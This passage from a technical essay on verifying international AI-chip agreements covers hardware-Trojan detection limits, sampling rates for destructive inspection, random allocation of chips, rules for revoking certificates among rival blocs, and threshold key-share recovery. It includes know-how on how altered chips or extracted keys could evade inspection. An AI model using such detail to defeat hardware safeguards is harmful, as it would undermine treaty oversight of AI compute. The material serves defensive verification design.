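Electrical tests are much faster and don't destroy the chip. An inspector can measure a chip's power use or other signals and look for unusual values. But *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the limit of such tests at Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a Trojan with fewer than about eight million would probably go undetected. The changes in the 2023 trial were much smaller, each a single cell. Designers can also build a circuit into the chip to detect tampering, but a dishonest factory could tamper with that circuit too.

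### Changes that leave the layout intact

The dopant sabotage that Cankaya warns about doesn't show in the layout, but *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope could reveal it on a test chip. The researchers who first demonstrated the sabotage in 2013 had assumed it could not. Sugawara's team photographed the layer of contacts just above the transistors. The microscope's beam charges these contacts differently depending on the dopants beneath, so contacts that should have looked the same differed in brightness.

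Dopant changes are thus visible in principle, which is more encouraging than Cankaya's account suggests. The difficulty is again scale. Dorschel and colleagues expect that good pictures of this kind for a whole die would be costly and hard to produce. Inspectors could reserve them for the random-number generator and the circuits that handle the keys, which take up little space and are where a hidden change would do the most damage to certificates. They would probably miss an altered dopant elsewhere on the die.

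### How many chips to open

Because imaging destroys chips and takes so long, inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose a batch contains n altered chips, and inspectors pick each chip in the batch with probability p. They miss one particular altered chip with probability 1 − p and all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of picking at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one device in a thousand. In a footnote, they describe this formula as the chance that inspectors pick none of the altered devices, but it gives the chance that they pick at least one. Their worked example correctly gives a 63% chance of catching at least one device when 1,000 have been altered.

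To reach a 95% chance, inspectors have to open a share p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of the batch. The last column of the table assumes that inspectors who open an altered chip miss the alteration half the time.

| Altered chips in the batch | Chance of a catch if inspectors open 1 in 1,000 | Share to open for a 95% chance | Share to open if inspections miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
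| 100 | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| 10 | 1% | 26% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% | Impossible |

If an inspection recognizes an altered chip with probability q, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. Halving q means inspectors must open about twice as many chips to keep the same chance of detection. Opening more chips helps when misses are random, such as when dust obscures one sample. If the altered cell looks identical to the correct one, q is zero and no number of inspections will find it. Spending on distinguishable cells and better images may therefore improve detection more than spending on extra samples.

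Opening one chip in a thousand would mean destroying 7,500 of the 7.5 million that JP Morgan expected NVIDIA to ship in 2026. At $25,000 each, they would be worth about $190 million, or 0.1% of the total. The main constraint is imaging. Aarne and Petrie accept this and would give the most expensive examination to only part of the sample. The formula for the chance of detection should then count only the chips in that part. If a tenth of the sample gets a full examination, only 1 in 10,000 chips is checked for Trojans that other tests can't find, and the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips falls from 63% to about 10%.

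A changed mask affects every die it prints, so altered dies usually fill whole wafers. Inspectors can therefore do better by sampling every wafer than by sampling at random. In the invented batch, taking one die from each of the 980 finished wafers, or 1.7% of the dies, would catch any change that affected a whole wafer, provided the examination recognized it. Picking the same number at random from the whole batch would catch a single altered wafer only about 64% of the time. Many of the samples could be dies that failed the wafer test, since the factory prints them with the same masks and would otherwise shred them.

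Inspectors need to sample finished chips as well as wafers, because a wafer sample can't reveal a later swap. Before the laboratory opens a chip, the inspectors should have it sign a random number, which makes it harder for the factory to substitute a clean chip. The samples also have to travel under seal, because a factory that has copied the device keys could load the right key into a clean chip. The co-signers then cancel the certificates of the chips the laboratory destroys, because otherwise the sampling would create certificates without chips.

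### Violations that need many chips and violations that need one

The sample size needed depends on what a cheater wants to do. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state would need a large number of compromised chips to train a powerful model in violation of an agreement. If it needed 10,000, opening one chip in every thousand would give a more than 99.99% chance of catching at least one compromised chip, provided the inspections work.

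A few compromised chips may be enough to fine-tune an existing model or run it for a forbidden purpose, although doing this on a large scale takes more. Stealing a model may require only one chip in a rival's data center, if it handles enough of the model and has a hidden way to send it out. No realistic sampling rate protects against this, so the buyer has to rely on other measures, such as controlling all the traffic that leaves the data center.

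### Sending chips to random testers and buyers

Random assignment makes small attacks harder because the cheater can't choose where an altered chip goes. Suppose each chip goes to one of four test facilities at random, and one of them is colluding with the cheater. A single altered chip has a 25% chance of reaching that facility. The chance that five altered chips all reach it is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. Otherwise, an honest facility receives at least one of them. Random assignment helps only if the honest facilities' tests can detect the change. If they run the usual functional tests and the Trojan stays dormant, they will pass the altered chip.

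Assigning chips to buyers at random makes it harder to target one buyer with an altered chip without being caught. Suppose a chipmaker wants to get an altered chip into the data centers of a state that buys 10% of its output. If the chipmaker can choose which chips the state receives, it needs to alter only one. If chips are assigned at random, each altered chip has a 10% chance of going to that state, and the chipmaker has to alter 29 for a 95% chance that at least one does. An inspectorate that opens 3% of all chips then has about a 59% chance of catching at least one of the 29, compared with 3% for a single altered chip.

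The same draw hinders a state that wants altered chips for itself. If the state buys 10% of the output and needs 1,000 altered chips, the factory has to alter about 10,000, and the other 9,000 go to customers who may open them.

These checks depend on a random draw that no party can influence. The factory should first seal the chips and submit the list of serial numbers. The parties then exchange hashes of random numbers before revealing the numbers, as the chips in Myst do with their points. They combine the revealed numbers to determine the destinations and the samples. A party could force a new draw by refusing to reveal its number, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a violation.

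Random assignment is commercially awkward because buyers order different models at different times, and a cloud company that has paid for 50,000 chips won't want to wait for a worldwide draw. The draw would have to be held separately for each model and delivery period. Smaller pools make it easier to guess where a chip will go. If one state is the only buyer of a special model, as could happen under export controls, the draw offers that state no protection.

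### When the chip matches a flawed design

Even a perfect match between picture and layout shows only that the factory followed the layout. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of backdoors, which is sensible for a company that designed the chip and worries about its supplier. A state that buys AI chips from a rival can't assume this. If the chipmaker put a backdoor into the design, every sampled chip would contain it and still match the layout.

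Baker and colleagues explain that two more checks are necessary if the designer is untrusted. Inspectors have to show that the layout matches the code engineers wrote to describe the circuit, and then that the code contains no backdoor. To check the layout against the code, they could reconstruct the circuit from the layout. They could also rerun the design software, but it may not produce the same layout twice, and running it for a modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

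A backdoor in the code can be even harder to find, because it may look like an ordinary engineering choice. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers. A chip that followed a weakened standard like this would match its layout and pass its tests but have a predictable key.

Mathematically proving that a circuit meets its specification is practical mainly for small, simple designs, which is a good reason to keep the security block small and separate from the rest of the chip. But a circuit can meet its specification and still be insecure, for example if the specification calls for a weak random-number generator. The parties therefore have to justify the specification to each other before the factory makes the first mask.

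## Keeping the certificates trustworthy after the chips leave the factory

After delivery, a chip may spend years in a building controlled by the government with the most to gain from misusing the chip's key. The parties therefore need a way to cancel certificates, and it has to keep working when they fall out.

### A genuine key in the wrong hands

In 2025, researchers obtained attestation keys from commercial server processors, as Sakurai reports in *TEE Anchor* (2026). Intel responded in a security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that it still considers such attacks out of scope for its products.

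Extracting a chip's private key doesn't change its device certificate, so the chipmaker's signature and every co-signature remain valid. Asking the chip to sign a random number doesn't reveal the theft either, because whoever has the key can sign it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue for chips that report their own location, since a thief could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

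If the chip is still running, it and the thief's server might report different software at the same moment, but checkers would notice only if they compared their records. An owner who ruined the chip to get the key avoids this risk, because only the server answers. Inspectors can respond as they would at the factory, by picking certificates at random and asking to see the chips. If a state has ruined 20 of its 20,000 chips, asking to see about 2,800 gives a 95% chance of including at least one of the ruined ones.

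A chip that survived the extraction would pass this test. Aarne and Petrie suggest that flexHEG devices log when they are switched off, so that the owner has to explain any gaps to inspectors. They also suggest tamper-resistant cameras over installed chips. Both measures would make it harder to work on a chip unnoticed, but real repairs will cause some gaps, and an owner can claim they caused the others too.

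### How a certificate is canceled

Revoking a certificate means canceling it before it expires. When a checker asks NVIDIA's online service about a certificate, the service returns a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample reply in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours. A checker can also include a random number in its request, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a field that shows whether the reply contains the same number. Requiring a match prevents anyone from reusing an old "good" reply.

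A government can run its own verifier and still depend on this service. Intel's GPU verifier, for example, runs locally but gets certificate status from NVIDIA. For isolated sites, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a local store of revocation data, which is available only by agreement with NVIDIA.

If checkers require a fresh status reply, withholding replies has the same effect as revoking the certificate. A government could make a rival's chips fail their checks within a day by ordering the chipmaker to stop answering the rival's requests. The same failure could also happen by accident. Richardson warns that an authority that loses its signing key can't issue new status replies or revocation lists, so every identity becomes invalid when the last ones expire.

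Rival states would be safer with a shared list that each of them stores and can check. Revocation could then work as follows:

1. A party names the certificates, gives a reason from an agreed list and submits its evidence.
2. The treaty body informs the owner, and inspectors ask to see the chips. An owner who produces a working chip has disproved a claim that the chip doesn't exist, but not a claim that somebody has copied its key.
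3. If enough parties agree, they sign an entry that names the certificates and gives the date when inspectors last had good reason to trust them. Reports signed after that date are doubtful.
4. The treaty body publishes a new list with a number, an expiry date and a hash of the previous list.
5. Each checker verifies the signatures, refuses any list with a lower number than the one it has, and rejects the certificates on the new list.

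### Who should be able to cancel

The parties have to decide how many of them must agree in the third step. The table covers the case where bloc A, bloc B and a treaty body each have a vote.

| Votes needed to revoke | What a hostile bloc can do alone | What happens if bloc B extracts a key |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Cancel all its rival's certificates | Bloc A can cancel the certificate at once |
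| Two of three | Nothing | Bloc A needs to convince the treaty body |
| All three | Block every revocation | The certificate stays valid as long as bloc B objects |

Requiring unanimity to revoke a certificate is the worst of these rules, since it gives a veto to the party that extracted the key. Letting any one party revoke is nearly as bad, because a bloc could revoke certificates to hurt a rival in an unrelated dispute. Requiring two of the three parties to agree is the best starting point, but it may be slow. The parties could add an emergency power that lets either bloc suspend up to 1% of the other's certificates for 30 days while the treaty body investigates. These limits would reduce the damage if a bloc abused the power.

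The harm from a wrongful revocation also depends on what happens to the chip afterward. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users with a revoked certificate to stop using the device or software and get a replacement. That advice is sound for a bank, but the parties to an arms agreement could keep the chip running, with inspectors guarding it or monitoring its traffic instead of relying on its reports. The agreement should therefore make switching off a chip a separate decision that requires more votes than revoking its certificate. Even so, a revocation could stop some work immediately, because some operators send confidential data only to chips that pass attestation.

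### A dispute over 20,000 certificates

Suppose the factory certifies 20,000 chips in one week, the most that week's signing key is allowed to sign. It sends 12,000 to bloc A, where the chipmaker is based, 5,000 to bloc B and 3,000 to other countries. Six months later, a former technician tells bloc B that someone at the test site copied all the device keys. Bloc B demands that the parties revoke the 20,000 certificates. The chipmaker refuses, saying that the technician is lying and that replacing the chips at $25,000 each would cost $500 million.

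Testing the chips can't show whether their keys were copied, because copying a key leaves the original in place and every chip would still pass. The logs from the sealed boxes on the test cables would show whether the tester had loaded keys into the chips or read out anything it shouldn't have. If the logs look normal, the remaining possibility is an altered chip that leaks its key some other way, and the laboratory would have to open samples from that week to check.

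If any one party could revoke certificates, bloc B could cancel all 20,000 based on the claim of a single witness, whom it might have paid. If revocation needed everyone's agreement, the chipmaker could block it by refusing, and anyone with the copied keys could keep using them. Under the two-of-three rule, the treaty body has the deciding vote when bloc B and the chipmaker disagree.

Much of the dispute can be settled without a vote, because the risk a chip poses depends on where it is. Bloc A could use copied keys to fake reports of good behavior by its own 12,000 chips. Bloc B is the party that relies on those reports, so despite the chipmaker's refusal, it can stop accepting them and ask for inspections instead.

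For the 5,000 chips in bloc B, the danger is that bloc A could forge evidence of cheating. Bloc B can't protect itself by ignoring the reports, since the forgeries would be meant for third parties. Owners should be able to revoke their own chips' certificates without anyone's consent. But a state could abuse this right to remove chips from the count, so revoked chips have to stay in the registry and open to inspection. The two-of-three vote is then needed only for the 3,000 chips in other countries, and for the 12,000 if bloc B wants third parties to stop trusting them too.

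If the chips have unused fuses for field entropy, as in Caliptra's design, the parties can repair the damage without replacing the chips. Each owner adds random bits to create a second identity key, and inspectors from both blocs watch the registration. At one minute per chip, all 20,000 would take about 333 hours. This is much cheaper than buying $500 million worth of new chips, but it wouldn't help if the chips were leaking their keys.

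### When a party stops signing

A co-signing bloc could also withhold its signature from new certificates to win a trade concession, which would hold up about $500 million worth of chips a week at the same price and volume.

Aarne and Petrie analyze a similar problem in an appendix on flexHEG devices, whose firmware would contain rules about permitted AI work. In their basic arrangement, every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, has to sign each change to the rules. Each version expires after a set time, for example three months, and a device locks if its owner hasn't installed a newer one. To prevent one approver from locking every device by refusing to sign, a subset of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current version.

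The extension rule is hard to get right. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centers. If an extension needs a majority and there are only three approvers, any two can refuse it and demand concessions from the third.

Aarne and Petrie also consider replacing the approvers with a system in which k of n votes are enough to change the rules. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a change, which they put at n − k. The correct number is n − k + 1. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, a state with three votes can't block a change, because the other seven votes are enough to pass it.

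This analysis applies only partly to certificates. A flexHEG rule governs a chip's future behavior, so the states have to keep agreeing on it. A device certificate records something that happened at the factory, so it doesn't need renewing, and every installed chip keeps a valid certificate even if the states deadlock. Withholding signatures therefore gives a state less power over certificates, since it affects only new chips and new revocations.

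The revocation list needs renewing, and making renewal easier than adding an entry works well here. Adding an entry could require two of the three votes, while one signature could renew an unchanged list for another month. A bloc might try to renew an old list to hide a recent revocation. An isolated flexHEG device couldn't detect that a newer set of rules existed, but a checker run by the other bloc would already have the newer list and would reject the old one.

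Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline ruleset, a restrictive set of rules that a device adopts when its current rules expire and that would always permit small computations. They consider this very challenging to build into early devices. The equivalent for certificates is simple because it runs in the checker's software. If the list expires, checkers can keep using the last one and mark every result as provisional, while inspectors visit more often. Inspections need to continue even if voting stops, because a key extracted during the deadlock would remain usable.

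The parties could require a co-signer that refuses to sign a new certificate to give a valid reason within seven days. If it gives none, or the treaty body's engineers find the reason false, the chip would ship with a note that one signature is missing. The objecting bloc could still refuse to trust that chip.

Aarne and Petrie point out that states could welcome a stronger veto that lets any single approver halt the industry, because AI development would then continue only with everyone's consent. This would be consistent policy for a state that considers AI an existential danger. But such a veto is a much larger power than checking where chips come from, and the parties should negotiate it openly instead of letting it emerge from the signing procedure.

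### When a state leaves

Suppose bloc A withdraws and sends the foreign witnesses home. Its chipmaker can still produce chips and sign certificates for them. The remaining parties should accept only certificates on the weekly lists that they signed while their witnesses were present. They also need to stop using the chipmaker's revocation service, because bloc A could make it reject all of bloc B's chips. They can do this only if they already have their own copies of the certificates and the revocation list.

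If bloc B leaves, its chips still have valid certificates, but inspectors can no longer visit the chips. The remaining parties should not revoke the certificates, because they are still true and inspectors may need them to identify chips that turn up on the black market. The parties should instead record the date of the last inspection and give less weight to the chips' reports as time passes.

A departing state's right to suspend or revoke other parties' certificates should end as soon as it gives notice. Otherwise it could use its last weeks in the agreement to attack its rivals' certificates. Its existing signatures can stay valid, because the weekly lists show when it made them.

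### Replacing a lost share

If the parties use separate signatures, a co-signer that loses its key can create a new one at a ceremony, and checkers add the new public key. A threshold key needs a different remedy, because its public key belongs to the whole group. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the secret was 7 and the parties' shares were 10, 2 and 5. If party 3 loses its share, the other two can still sign, but either can now block a signature by refusing. If one of them also loses its share, nobody can sign with that key again.

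Parties 1 and 2 can restore the missing share without revealing their own or assembling the secret. Their two points determine the line, so they also determine its height at 3:

f(3) = 2·f(2) − f(1) (mod 11)

Party 1 contributes −10, which is 1 modulo 11, and party 2 contributes 2 × 2 = 4. They can't send these numbers to party 3, which could work out their shares from them. They disguise them as follows:

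1. Party 1 splits its 1 into 8 and 4, which add up to 12, or 1 modulo 11. It keeps the 8 and gives the 4 to party 2.
2. Party 2 splits its 4 into 9 and 6, which add up to 15, or 4. It keeps the 9 and gives the 6 to party 1.
3. Party 1 sends party 3 the sum 8 + 6 = 14, or 3. Party 2 sends 4 + 9 = 13, or 2.
4. Party 3 adds 3 and 2 to get 5, its old share.

Party 3 can check the result against the public key for its share. Dividing 2⁵ by 23 leaves a remainder of 9, which matches the value the group has on record. The group can use the same method to admit a new member, by computing the line's height at 4 instead of 3.

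If a thief might have the lost share, the parties should then change all three shares. The earlier example did this by adding 5i to party i's share, which leaves the secret and the public key unchanged. So that nobody controls the number 5, each party picks its own slope and sends every other party that slope multiplied by the recipient's number. Slopes of 1, 6 and 9, for example, add up to 16, which is 5 modulo 11. Each party also publishes 2 raised to the power of its slope, so the others can check that the numbers they received lie on a line through zero, because a line that missed zero would change the secret.

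Issuing new shares of the signing key works well when a share is lost or stolen, but poorly when a party withdraws, because the old shares can still be combined to sign. After a withdrawal, the remaining parties should create a new key and re-sign the list of certified chips with it.

### Chips that nobody watched

Millions of AI chips already have keys installed without a foreign witness. The parties would first have to find these chips. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on the chipmakers' records and any government registries. They expect high coverage, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in large data centers and have to keep records for export controls. They think it would be much harder to prove that no government has a secret data center.

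The parties can then give each chip in the census a second certificate. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data-center hardware standards, has drafted a method for this with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom. A data-center operator issues its own certificate for a chip after checking the vendor's:

1. The operator chooses one of the chip's identity keys. Some depend only on the factory secret, while others also depend on the owner's random bits or on the firmware.
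2. It sends the chip a new random number and asks for a certificate request for that key.
3. The chip returns the request in an envelope signed by an attestation key that the vendor's certificates already cover. The envelope contains the random number and a list of what the chosen key depends on.
4. The operator checks the envelope and the vendor's certificates. It can also compare them with other evidence, such as delivery records.
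5. It signs a certificate for the chosen key under its own root and loads it into the chip. Its checkers then rely on the operator's root instead of the vendor's.

The envelope shows which device sent the request, which the standard command for certificate requests doesn't do.

After this procedure, the operator no longer depends on the vendor to keep its signing keys safe. If somebody steals those keys a year later and certifies phantom chips, the operator's checkers will reject those chips and still accept the ones already enrolled. If the chosen key includes the operator's own random bits, the operator also gets the protection of field entropy.

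If a key depends on the firmware, changing the firmware changes the key, and the certificate no longer matches. The Open Compute Project's draft calls this deactivation and distinguishes it from revocation, because the certificate works again if the owner reinstalls the old firmware. The draft leaves revocation to other standards, so the parties would need a shared list like the one described above.

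Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, certifies a processor's identification number instead of its key. An organization signs the number, and a checker compares it with the one in the vendor's evidence. Issuing a certificate takes about 6 to 7 milliseconds, and the extra check takes about 5. The organization can revoke a certificate without waiting for the vendor. But the checker still relies on the vendor's certificates to connect the number to a key. A dishonest vendor could certify a different key under the same number, and the organization's certificate would still match. Rival states should therefore certify the key, as the Open Compute Project does.

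They also have to choose who issues the second certificate. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes an Intel scheme, similar to Sakurai's, in which an owner signs a statement that a machine belongs to it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats the data-center operator as a neutral third party, on the assumption that an operator that attacked its own machines would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud company, but a government that wants to cheat on an arms agreement may have no paying customers to lose.

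An arrangement run by the Proof of Cloud Alliance is closer to what rival states need. According to Sakurai, several independent organizations jointly keep a signed registry of where machines are. Members may have to visit a machine before it is added, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai considers this more burdensome than letting each organization decide alone. The extra work is justified between rival states, because a certificate that bloc B issues for its own chips gives bloc A little reason to trust them.

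The treaty body could therefore issue the second certificates itself, with inspectors from both blocs connecting their own equipment to each chip at the racks. For products that can't store an outside certificate, such as the separate security chips on NVIDIA's boards, the treaty body can keep the certificate in its own registry, provided its checkers know to look there.

Even enrollment in person can't secure a key that was copied at the factory. If someone copied a device key in 2024 and inspectors certify the same key in 2027, the copy will work as well as the original under both certificates. Field entropy solves this only for unaltered chips with unused fuses. For older chips with no unused fuses, a second certificate still helps inspectors count chips, because it ties a chip they have seen to a key they can test again. The parties should check what those chips are computing by other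 means, such as traffic taps and guards.
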